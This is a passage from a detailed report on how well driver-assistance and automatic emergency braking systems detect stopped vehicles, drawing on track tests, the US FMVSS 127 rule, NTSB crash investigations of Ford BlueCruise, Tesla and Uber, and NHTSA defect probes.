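Low test speeds can therefore make AEB look better than it is on fast roads. IIHS used to rate AEB by driving cars toward a stopped vehicle at 12 and 25 mph, but decided to drop that test from its award criteria. In a separate study, a first step towards deciding whether to replace the test, an IIHS researcher found that only 3% of police-reported rear-end crashes happen on roads with speed limits that low. The low speeds were partly justified when IIHS designed the test, because the cars that did best at them also did best at higher speeds. But a buyer cannot learn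 from a ranking whether even the best car would stop from 60 mph.

Some tests examine the assisted driving itself, not just AEB, which is the last safeguard. In an older AAA test, cars using driver assistance hit a disabled vehicle in 66% of encounters, according to *Waymo's AAA study tests the limits of driver assist systems*. Waymo runs driverless taxis and has an interest in showing the limits of driver assistance, but the figure comes from AAA.

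The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) also grades assisted driving. In *Euro NCAP's Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025), four of nine cars earned the grade "Very Good", while a Tesla and a Volvo fared worse. The grade covers both how well the car keeps the driver engaged and how well it avoids crashes. Euro NCAP criticised Tesla, for instance, for misleading consumers through the name and marketing of Autopilot. Driver engagement matters for safety because an attentive driver may catch what the car misses, but including it means that the overall grade does not measure how often a car detects a stopped vehicle.

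### Thirty-six cars on a closed highway

The largest of these tests took place in China. In July 2025 Dongchedi, a car platform owned by ByteDance, published the results of driving 36 models with assisted driving through staged hazards on a highway it had closed for the test. *Profit's Tesla beats Chinese rivals in assisted driving test* (2025) reports that the state broadcaster CCTV took part. Each car attempted each of the six highway scenarios once, for a total of 216 runs. The headline of *Electrek's Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) wrongly gives this total as the number of crashes.

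According to the news site iChongqing, 47% of the cars avoided danger at night-time roadworks with a truck, and 15 models passed none of the highway scenarios. The average pass rate across all scenarios was 35.74%. Dongchedi also ran nine urban scenarios, and in one of these 58% of the cars stopped for a child who ran into the road. Two Teslas did best on the highway, each passing five of the six scenarios. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Outperforms Rivals In China's Toughest Test Yet* (InsideEVs) reports that the Model 3 failed the wild boar scenario and the Model X failed the construction zone. The next-best cars passed three. The Xiaomi SU7 Ultra passed one, according to *Tesla Responds to Dongchedi Test* (ChinaEVHome, 2025).

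Each car attempted each scenario only once, so luck could explain part of the ranking. Based on the published results, at most 67 of the 216 highway runs (31%) ended in a pass. If every car had had a 31% chance of passing each scenario, about four models would have failed all six, but 15 did. It would also have been unusual for two models to pass five scenarios, as two did. The cars therefore probably did differ. The difference between a model with one pass and a model with two is much less informative, and a second day of testing might well have reversed it.

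A failed run also doesn't show that the car missed the truck, since it may have detected the truck but braked too late or planned a poor path around it. To tell these failures apart, testers would need to know when each car detected the truck and whether it alerted the driver.

### The American braking standard

In the United States, track tests are due to become a legal minimum under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued as a final rule in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) and forward collision warning on all new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). Both systems must work for a vehicle ahead at speeds from just above 10 km/h up to 145 km/h (90 mph), and AEB must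 work for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h (45 mph).

The track tests, in which the car must not touch the target, use lower speeds. In 2023, NHTSA proposed speeds of up to 80 km/h (50 mph) if the driver does not brake and up to 100 km/h (62 mph) if the driver does. The final rule adopted most of the proposal, and *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) gives 62 mph as its top speed for avoiding a vehicle ahead. That leaves out many serious crashes. In 2019, 38% of fatal rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck struck the vehicle ahead happened on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more.

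The standard requires pedestrian AEB to work in darkness as well as daylight. This is demanding but important, because 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark. NHTSA also included tests for false activation, so a car that brakes for everything would fail.

The deadline for most makers is 1 September 2029. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the following month while the government reviewed the rule. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. This extension is only a proposal, although some trade outlets, including Land Line (*NHTSA*), described it as settled. The 2029 deadline still applies unless NHTSA adopts the extension.

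NHTSA's assessment of automatic emergency braking has become less favorable. In 2024 it noted that many cars from the 2019 and 2020 model years had repeatedly avoided the target, even at higher speeds than its ratings then used. In 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to *CollisionWeek's NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models performed poorly at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates call the proposed extension unnecessary.

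The two assessments do not necessarily conflict, because every model on sale has to meet a standard, so it is not enough that many are good. The Alliance goes further. *Boursorama's Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says carmakers consider stopping from 62 mph unrealistic and predict erratic braking if the rule is unchanged. Their forecast should be discounted somewhat because they would bear the cost of compliance, but a car that must recognise targets from further away does face a harder trade-off between misses and false alarms.

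S&P Global's *Tesla Model Y becomes first vehicle to pass NHTSA's eight-point ADAS test* reports that later-built 2026 Model Ys met the agency's new pass/fail criteria for driver assistance. Those criteria are part of NHTSA's consumer rating programme, so the result does not establish that the car would meet FMVSS 127.

In 2023, NHTSA also proposed that FMVSS 127 require cars to notify the driver of any malfunction that stops AEB from meeting the standard's requirements. *FenderBender's Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* reports that the 2026 proposal adds procedures to check this. The notice would cover a fault such as a broken radar, but not a van that a working system failed to detect.

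### Objects nobody thought to test

Track tests are good for comparing cars because testers can keep the target, speed and light the same for each one. Testers can also repeat a run after a software update to see whether the car has improved. They can raise the speed until the car fails, which reveals a limit that the manual may state only vaguely.

If a car stops in all of ten test runs, the true rate at which it hits that target could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. The runs also don't measure how often drivers meet such a target on the road, or whether they would be looking when they did.

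The choice of target is a more basic limit. Harris and colleagues explain that the "lead vehicle" in FMVSS 127 is a test vehicle in the same lane that faces the same way as the approaching car. A car could therefore meet the standard in full and still miss a trailer standing across the lane or an overturned truck with its roof towards traffic.

After the Chinese results were published, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was adding training data from its simulator and test tracks to pass all six highway scenarios, InsideEVs reported. That may well make Teslas safer around the tested hazards, such as wild boar, but a later pass would be weaker evidence of how they handle an animal or a piece of debris that was not in the test.

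## Crash investigations: what the car recorded before impact

When a car fails a run on a test track, testers can rarely tell whether it missed the target or detected it too late. After a real crash, investigators sometimes can, because many cars store a few seconds of data when the airbags fire. These data usually include speed and braking. Some cars also store where the driver was looking, and a few store which objects the driving system had detected.

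The most detailed record here comes from the NTSB's investigations of two fatal crashes in early 2024. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, at night on an interstate highway. Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered before impact in either crash.

### San Antonio: a stopped Honda on a straight, lit road

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit the back of a Honda CR-V stopped in the same lane. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), and the limit was 70 mph. The Honda overturned and its driver died. The Ford's driver had minor injuries.

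Conditions were good for seeing the Honda. The road was dry and straight, street lamps lit every lane, and the Honda was in view from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, and a stretched bulb filament indicated that a brake or parking light was on at impact.

A woman driving a Chevrolet Cruze had come upon the Honda shortly before. She moved quickly into the right lane and then, in her mirror, saw the Ford hit the Honda. The NTSB concluded that this was not a case of her car hiding the Honda from the Ford until the last moment. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed between her lane change and the crash, and the Ford's driver reported seeing no other car, so the Ford was probably well behind her. She too remembered no lights on the Honda, but she was steering and controlling her speed herself, and she avoided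 it at an estimated 65 to 70 mph.

The Ford's driver, aged 44, was following directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds before impact, he looked at the centre screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Police evaluated him at the scene and saw no signs of intoxication.

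Glances this short can be enough to notice a hazard, but mainly when people expect one. In a study the NTSB cites, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) briefly showed people road scenes, only 1% of which contained a hazard. The viewers missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. On a nearly empty highway at night, the Ford's driver had little reason to expect a stopped car.

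The car did alert him to look at the road, with a message and a chime 29 seconds before impact and again at 8 seconds, because he had looked away for at least five seconds. At the second alert, the Honda was in view about 267 metres ahead. With the assumptions used earlier, a driver who responds in 2.5 seconds needs about 163 metres to stop from 120 km/h, so the alert came early enough. But it depended only on where he was looking, and the car would have given the same alert on an empty road. The alert clears when the driver looks ahead, and within a few seconds he was looking at the screen again.

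Nobody knows what the Ford's sensors registered. One module should have stored the detected objects, any collision warning and images from the forward camera, but it recorded nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power could explain this, although the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash. Another module recorded that AEB was switched on but that the system never requested it. This would be consistent with the system never detecting the Honda, or detecting it with too little confidence to brake.

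### Philadelphia: an empty lane in the data

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E was travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in that lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Mach-E hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the cars, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

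This time the module worked. It stored the last two seconds before impact, with five readings a second:

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra, from the Ford's speed | Vehicle ahead, according to the system | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.7 m to the right | None |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.1 m to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle | None |
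| 0.4 s | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead | None |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead | None |
| 0 s | 0 m | Stationary | Requested |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had been ahead of the Ford in the left lane. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers further on. Once the Genesis had left the Ford's path, the system registered no vehicle within 150 metres for about a second, while the Ford's distance to the stationary Elantra ahead fell from 51 to 19 metres.

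The forward camera took a picture one second before impact, when the Elantra was about 30 metres away. Despite the low resolution, investigators could make out the car and what looked like a person beside it. The camera software registered no threat. It also registered no blockage, so an alert for a blocked sensor would not have helped.

The stored object data combine radar and camera output, so they do not show whether the radar missed the Elantra or the software discarded the echo. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds probably came from radar, because the camera had still not registered a threat.

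Better detection in those last two seconds would probably have made the crash less severe but not prevented it. Even if the system had recognised the Elantra as soon as the Genesis disappeared from the data, 1.6 seconds before impact, the Ford would still have hit the Elantra at about 70 km/h (44 mph). This assumes that the brakes took 0.2 seconds to act and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second.

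It is uncertain whether the Elantra could have been detected earlier. The curve allowed a clear view of it from at least 160 metres, but the Genesis may have blocked that view. Because the module kept only two seconds of data, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

The Ford's speed mattered a great deal because a driver who responds in 2.5 seconds needs about 156 metres to stop from 72.4 mph, almost the whole clear view, but only about 79 metres from 45 mph. Even at the lower speed, the driver would have had to be watching the road. A picture taken inside the car two seconds before impact showed her holding what looked like a phone. The NTSB estimated the 23-year-old's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found the active ingredient of cannabis.

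### Why the Fords did not brake

Both crashes happened above 65 mph. At those speeds, Ford's cruise control does not slow for vehicles it has never detected moving, no matter how high the detection confidence, so AEB was the only system that could have braked.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) in the Mach-E activates only at the highest confidence level on a scale from 0 to 5. In the Philadelphia crash, the recorded confidence was still 0 when the Elantra was 8 metres away. The collision warning has no such threshold, but the system requested it only in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car does not record whether a requested warning sounds. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current AEB of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle when the car is travelling at high speed in the dark.

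Ford's owner's manual states that automatic emergency braking and the collision warning can detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car can reach, though it cautions that they may perform worse at night. It does not mention that above 65 mph, the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. The Volvo and Polestar manuals do describe a similar limit.

Test results would not have alerted a buyer either. The Mach-E had done well in tests by the American government, IIHS and Euro NCAP, but cars approached a stopped vehicle at only up to 25 mph in the two American AEB programmes and up to about 50 mph in the European one. The NTSB found it unsurprising that AEB did not respond effectively at more than 70 mph.

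Late braking can still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) away. In crash research the agency cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. These figures are relevant to the San Antonio crash, where the victim was in his car, but much less relevant to the Philadelphia crash, where one victim was on foot and the other was climbing out of a car.

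### How the monitoring counted both drivers as attentive

Ford's BlueCruise monitors the driver with a camera on the steering column and gives an alert when the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight. If the driver does not respond, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes. The timer restarts whenever the camera registers a look at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds.

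A driver could therefore watch the road just 4% of the time and never get an alert, by repeatedly looking away for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds.

The San Antonio driver's pattern was less extreme but had the same effect. He spent at most one of the last five seconds looking at the road, and the system classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. None of his recorded glances at the screen exceeded two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends in its design guidelines for in-car electronics. Counting the two earlier alerts, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

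Euro NCAP's criteria would have closed the loophole. They require an alert once a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. They may not have prevented the crash, though. The driver had already looked away for at least 10 seconds by the time of the second alert, so an alert based on the total might have come only slightly earlier, and he would still have had to keep looking at the road afterwards.

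In Philadelphia the monitoring failed in a different way. It recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and rated her as attentive with high confidence. To test this, investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. The camera sits below the top of the wheel, so a phone held there can block the driver's view of the road without appearing in the camera's image.

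The car had also alerted the Philadelphia driver to look at the road 26 seconds before the crash. She then appeared to do so. The NTSB believes she may have positioned the phone to avoid further alerts, but it could not examine the phone or interview her.

### What the NTSB blamed, and what it recommended

The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of each crash. It attributed both failures to overreliance on the automation and to distraction, probably by the navigation screen in San Antonio and a phone in Philadelphia. It also attributed the Philadelphia driver's failure to the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis. It concluded that both drivers had enough opportunity to identify the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

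That seems fair for San Antonio, where the road was straight and lit and another driver had just avoided the same car. It is less certain for Philadelphia. The driver of the Genesis avoided the stopped cars but crashed anyway. The NTSB thinks an attentive driver would *likely* have had time at the speed limit, but the Ford was going 27 mph over it.

Oddly, the NTSB lists the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor in San Antonio, where the detection data are missing, but not in Philadelphia, where the data show an empty lane. For Philadelphia, it names the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate speed control properly with BlueCruise.

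Drivers can use BlueCruise without the function that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. This function was almost certainly off in Philadelphia, because it allows at most 20 mph above the limit. Even if it had been on, its most permissive setting would have allowed 65 mph in the 45 mph zone.

IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, and the NTSB praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways and for monitoring the driver's gaze with a camera.

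The investigation led to six new recommendations. Two went to Ford, and both concern its new vehicles:

- The driver monitoring should recognise repeated short distractions and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it. Its alerts should also be timed to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible.
- BlueCruise should work only with AEB switched on, which drivers can currently turn off. It should also limit speeding in a way that takes account of the system's capabilities and the complexity of the road.

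In three of its recommendations, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2, a record of what the automation was doing before a crash, and automatic notification of the manufacturer when a reportable crash occurs. In the sixth, it asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds suited to their abilities.

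In its six recommendations, the NTSB does not directly ask Ford to make its cars better at detecting stopped vehicles. It believes the new US standard for automatic emergency braking (AEB) addresses such crashes. Above 62 mph, however, the standard requires AEB to activate but doesn't specify how much it must slow the car. The NTSB calls the benefit speculative at speeds like those in the San Antonio crash.

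The NTSB (2026) announced its findings under a headline about the drivers' overreliance, but its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, directed her statement at manufacturers and regulators. The headline and the statement are compatible. Both drivers failed at a task that was legally theirs, but people are known to be poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, so manufacturers can expect such failures and design for them.

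### Williston and Tempe

The first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. The car drove under the trailer at about 74 mph without braking, and its driver died. The collision warning and AEB did not activate. Both were designed mainly to respond to vehicles travelling ahead in the same lane, not to a trailer broadside to the car.

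The board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers disengage from driving for long periods. The car monitored the driver's attention by measuring the force he applied to the steering wheel. According to the NTSB, it detected force for a total of 25 seconds during the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

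The crash in Tempe, Arizona, was different because the car detected the victim. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle, with a safety operator at the wheel, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The board's 2019 report found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then switched between labelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside crossings.

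The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's automation was driving. The operator heard no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been watching her phone. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures and supervision among the contributing factors.

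The Tempe record is useful because it shows a miss that happened between detection and response. The sensors picked up Herzberg in ample time to stop, so counting raw detections would have made the encounter look like a success. The record is weaker evidence about cars on sale because the vehicle was experimental.

### Two crashes on Chinese expressways

The Changan crash in Jiangxi in October 2025, described earlier, resembles the San Antonio crash in that the car missed a vehicle standing in its lane and the distracted driver did not catch the mistake. His hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in that time, far more than it needs to stop. But having hands off the wheel does not establish where a driver is looking, and the gaze data from the two Fords are much better evidence of that.

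A Xiaomi SU7 that crashed in Anhui Province in March 2025 did give a warning. The car was using navigation-assisted driving at 116 km/h and approaching roadworks that closed its lane. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, steering and braking. Within a few seconds of the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, killing three students.

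If the warning came two seconds before impact, the car was about 64 metres from the barrier. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond would have hit it before braking. This driver responded faster but still had too little room to avoid the crash. The car did give a warning, but it left almost no time to take over.

Xiaomi also stated that AEB in this version of the car did not respond to objects such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers, so it might have ignored part of the roadworks even with more time to react. The timeline comes from the manufacturer, which has an interest in how people read it, although its main events reflect badly on the car.

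### Fairfield: a driver's statement and no published data

Late on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove at freeway speed into a closed section of Interstate 80 near Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, the California Highway Patrol had closed four lanes with flares and cones while it investigated an earlier fatal crash. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep and that the car was using Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name.

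If the driver is right, the car missed a patrol car in a brightly marked closure, and the driver monitoring did not stop him from using the system while asleep. But his statement is the main evidence so far. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators have not independently confirmed that Full Self-Driving was active at impact. Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* adds that the highway patrol did not say whether the system had been engaged throughout. Police also had not disclosed whether the car gave any alerts, according to Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026).

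Drivers can give honest but inaccurate accounts of such crashes. The San Antonio driver told Ford that he remembered no alerts, but the car had recorded two. The Philadelphia driver estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph, but she was driving faster than 70. A driver who was asleep is even less likely to know what the car was doing at impact.

Investigators also need to know whether the driver overrode the system. A driver can do this by pressing the accelerator, sometimes unintentionally. After a crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, investigators found that the driver had overridden the driving system, so the crash could not be attributed simply to a missed hazard. The Philadelphia Ford recorded whether the driver overrode AEB by steering or accelerating, and its data showed no override before impact. Until investigators publish comparable data from Fairfield, that crash should not count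 as evidence for or against the car's perception.

In June 2024, a Tesla hit a parked police car at the scene of a fatal crash in Fullerton, California. The driver said he had been using a self-driving mode while on his phone, but Digital Trends reports that police did not confirm whether either of Tesla's systems was active.

### Why these cases cannot give a rate

Investigations like these can establish that a particular kind of miss happens and in what order events occurred. The Philadelphia data, for instance, rule out that the car detected the Elantra early and the driver ignored its warnings. Such investigations cannot be used to estimate how often a Mach-E misses a stopped car, because nobody counted the encounters that ended without a crash.

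The selection also skews the evidence about drivers. In all its earlier investigations of Level 2 crashes, the NTSB found inattention or distraction stemming from overreliance on the automation. One would expect roughly this result even if most drivers were attentive, because an attentive driver usually prevents the crash, which leaves nothing to investigate. The cases therefore cannot show what share of drivers fail when the car misses a hazard.

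Even fatal crashes can escape a carmaker's notice. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either car. American rules do not require cars to record what a Level 2 system was doing. The European Union requires new cars to record the status of their crash-avoidance systems in the 30 seconds before a crash. With a record that long, investigators could probably have determined when the Genesis left the Ford's lane.

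| Crash | What lay in the lane | What the system registered | Alerts | The driver | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | A trailer crossing the road | No threat | None for the trailer | Inattentive | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver relied too much on automation |
| Tempe, 2018 | A woman pushing a bicycle | Detected her 5.6 s before impact but kept changing the label | A sound 0.2 s before impact | Watching a phone | Operator failed to monitor the road; Uber's safety procedures contributed |
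| San Antonio, 2024 | A stopped Honda | Unknown, because the module recorded nothing | Two to look at the road, the last 8 s before impact; collision warning unknown | Looking mostly at the screen | Distraction and overreliance; the car's inability to detect the Honda contributed |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | A stopped Elantra and Prius | No vehicle, then the Elantra 0.4 s before impact | One to look at the road, 26 s before; collision warning requested in the last 0.2 s | Impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone | Impairment, distraction and overreliance; speed and Ford's speed control contributed |
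| Anhui, 2025 | Roadworks and a concrete barrier | An obstacle, a few seconds before impact | An obstacle warning | Took over about a second after the warning | Sequence known from Xiaomi's timeline |
| Jiangxi, 2025 | A broken-down semi-trailer | Did not detect the trailer | No detection to trigger one | Hands off the wheel for about 13 s | Over-reliance and distraction |
| Fairfield, 2026 | A parked patrol car in closed lanes | Not published | Not published | Says he was asleep | Unresolved; use of Full Self-Driving unconfirmed |

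## Defect investigations: patterns across whole fleets

The NTSB investigates why a crash happened, while NHTSA, which enforces American vehicle safety law, investigates whether a whole fleet of cars shares a dangerous defect. NHTSA compares crashes involving the same system. It also receives complaints from drivers who braked in time, so it learns of some missed hazards that crash investigators never hear about.

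### From complaint to recall

NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation when complaints, crash reports or other data point to a possible safety defect. It upgrades the case to an engineering analysis when it has found enough information to suggest the problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. At that stage NHTSA may test cars itself and ask the manufacturer for more technical detail. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* calls the engineering analysis the highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall.

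The process can take years. Reuters' *US safety agency ends power steering probe into 376,000 Tesla EVs* describes a case that went through every stage. NHTSA began evaluating reports of lost power steering in July 2023 and upgraded the investigation in early 2024. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in early 2025, and NHTSA closed the case in June 2025. Tesla said the recall was not a response to the investigation, so a recall that follows an investigation may not be a result of it.

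Other investigations end without an upgrade. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. NHTSA cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. False braking is the opposite problem to a missed hazard. In these cars it was apparently less dangerous than one might fear, though it might become more dangerous if Tesla made the software brake much more readily.

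NHTSA's main tool is the information request, a letter of questions that the maker must answer. A maker that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. These requests let NHTSA obtain test results, internal messages and design documents. If a car did not brake before a crash, the design documents can show whether its maker had decided that it shouldn't, which crash data may not show.

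### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash a Tesla killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. NHTSA learned of seven from mandatory crash reports or the media, and of the other two from Tesla.

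The investigation concerns Tesla's degradation detection, which checks the cameras' view. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras alone. Tesla developed the check when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021, and sent it to existing cars as a software update. Jalopnik quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, on why the company switched radar off. He said that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning that it added more noise than useful information.

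Degradation detection is meant to recognise glare and alert the driver, who can then slow down or take over. The system might still miss a car hidden by the glare, but if the alert came early enough, the driver would already know that the system's view was impaired.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving should warn the driver when poor visibility impairs its cameras. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, though NHTSA does not say how many. In each of these, Full Self-Driving had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same poor visibility had therefore kept the system both from tracking the vehicle and from warning the driver in time.

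Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, a day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because an earlier alert can still come too late. Nine crashes are also too few to predict how often the update would help. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, the share it might affect could be anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

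NHTSA is concerned about both the original software and the updated version. In March 2026, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

Tesla described another remedy in an April 2025 earnings call. It said that a breakthrough it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if it does, it would probably help less with the other two conditions, fog and dust, which scatter light before it reaches the camera.

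Jalopnik argues for radar instead, since fog, dust and glare have little effect on it. Radar would probably help a car track a moving vehicle ahead in fog, but it is less certain to help with a stopped one, because the software may discard its echo, as Ford's cruise control does at highway speed.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, the day it closed the evaluation of unexpected braking, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the most informative one divides the time before a driver takes over into intervals:

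| Interval that Tesla must report | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| From when the fog, glare or dust comes into view to when the system recognises it | How long the car drives with impaired cameras without detecting the problem |
| From recognition to the alert | How long the system has evidence of a problem before the driver gets a warning |
| From recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage | How long the system takes to decide whether it can continue |
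| From the alert to disengagement | How long the driver has to take over while the system is still driving |

Short intervals are better in the first three rows, but a longer one is better in the last.

Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 120 km/h and is 250 metres from a stopped car when low sun begins to blind its cameras. Under the earlier assumptions, a driver needs about 163 metres to respond and stop. The software therefore has 87 metres, or 2.6 seconds, to recognise the glare and alert the driver. If it takes three seconds, a driver who responds within the assumed time still hits the car at about 48 km/h. This assumes that the driver can see the stopped car. In thick fog the driver may not see it either, so the alert would have to come early enough for the driver to slow down before entering the fog.

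NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. Changing the alert threshold or chime cannot help in those conditions, because nothing triggers the alert. Tesla could declare them as limitations in the manual, but the driver would still have to recognise them on the road.

Several other requests concern how noticeable the alerts are and how often they are wrong. In 2024 an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why. Without a chime, a driver who is looking away from the screen can miss the alert. NHTSA also requests the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the software, and each version's trigger threshold, which sets the trade-off between false alarms and misses. It also asks whether changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility led to more misses.

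Tesla had already given NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and has asked for all related messages and test records. The title alone does not establish what Tesla's engineers concluded.

NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening. It therefore lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post about the system's trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believed him would have less reason to take over in fog.

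Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to reply. Neither its reply nor any later decision by NHTSA appears to be public. A published reply might reveal little, since Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the earlier evaluation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla claims better detection of debris and animals, better speed handling in bad weather, and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. Tesla also says that driver monitoring is less strict in the faster driving profiles, so some drivers may be watching the road less closely when the system misses a hazard.

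### Why Ford's cruise control ignores stationary objects

The fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation of BlueCruise in April 2024 (NHTSA, *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, 2024). The agency upgraded the case in January 2025 to an engineering analysis covering 129,222 Mustang Mach-Es.

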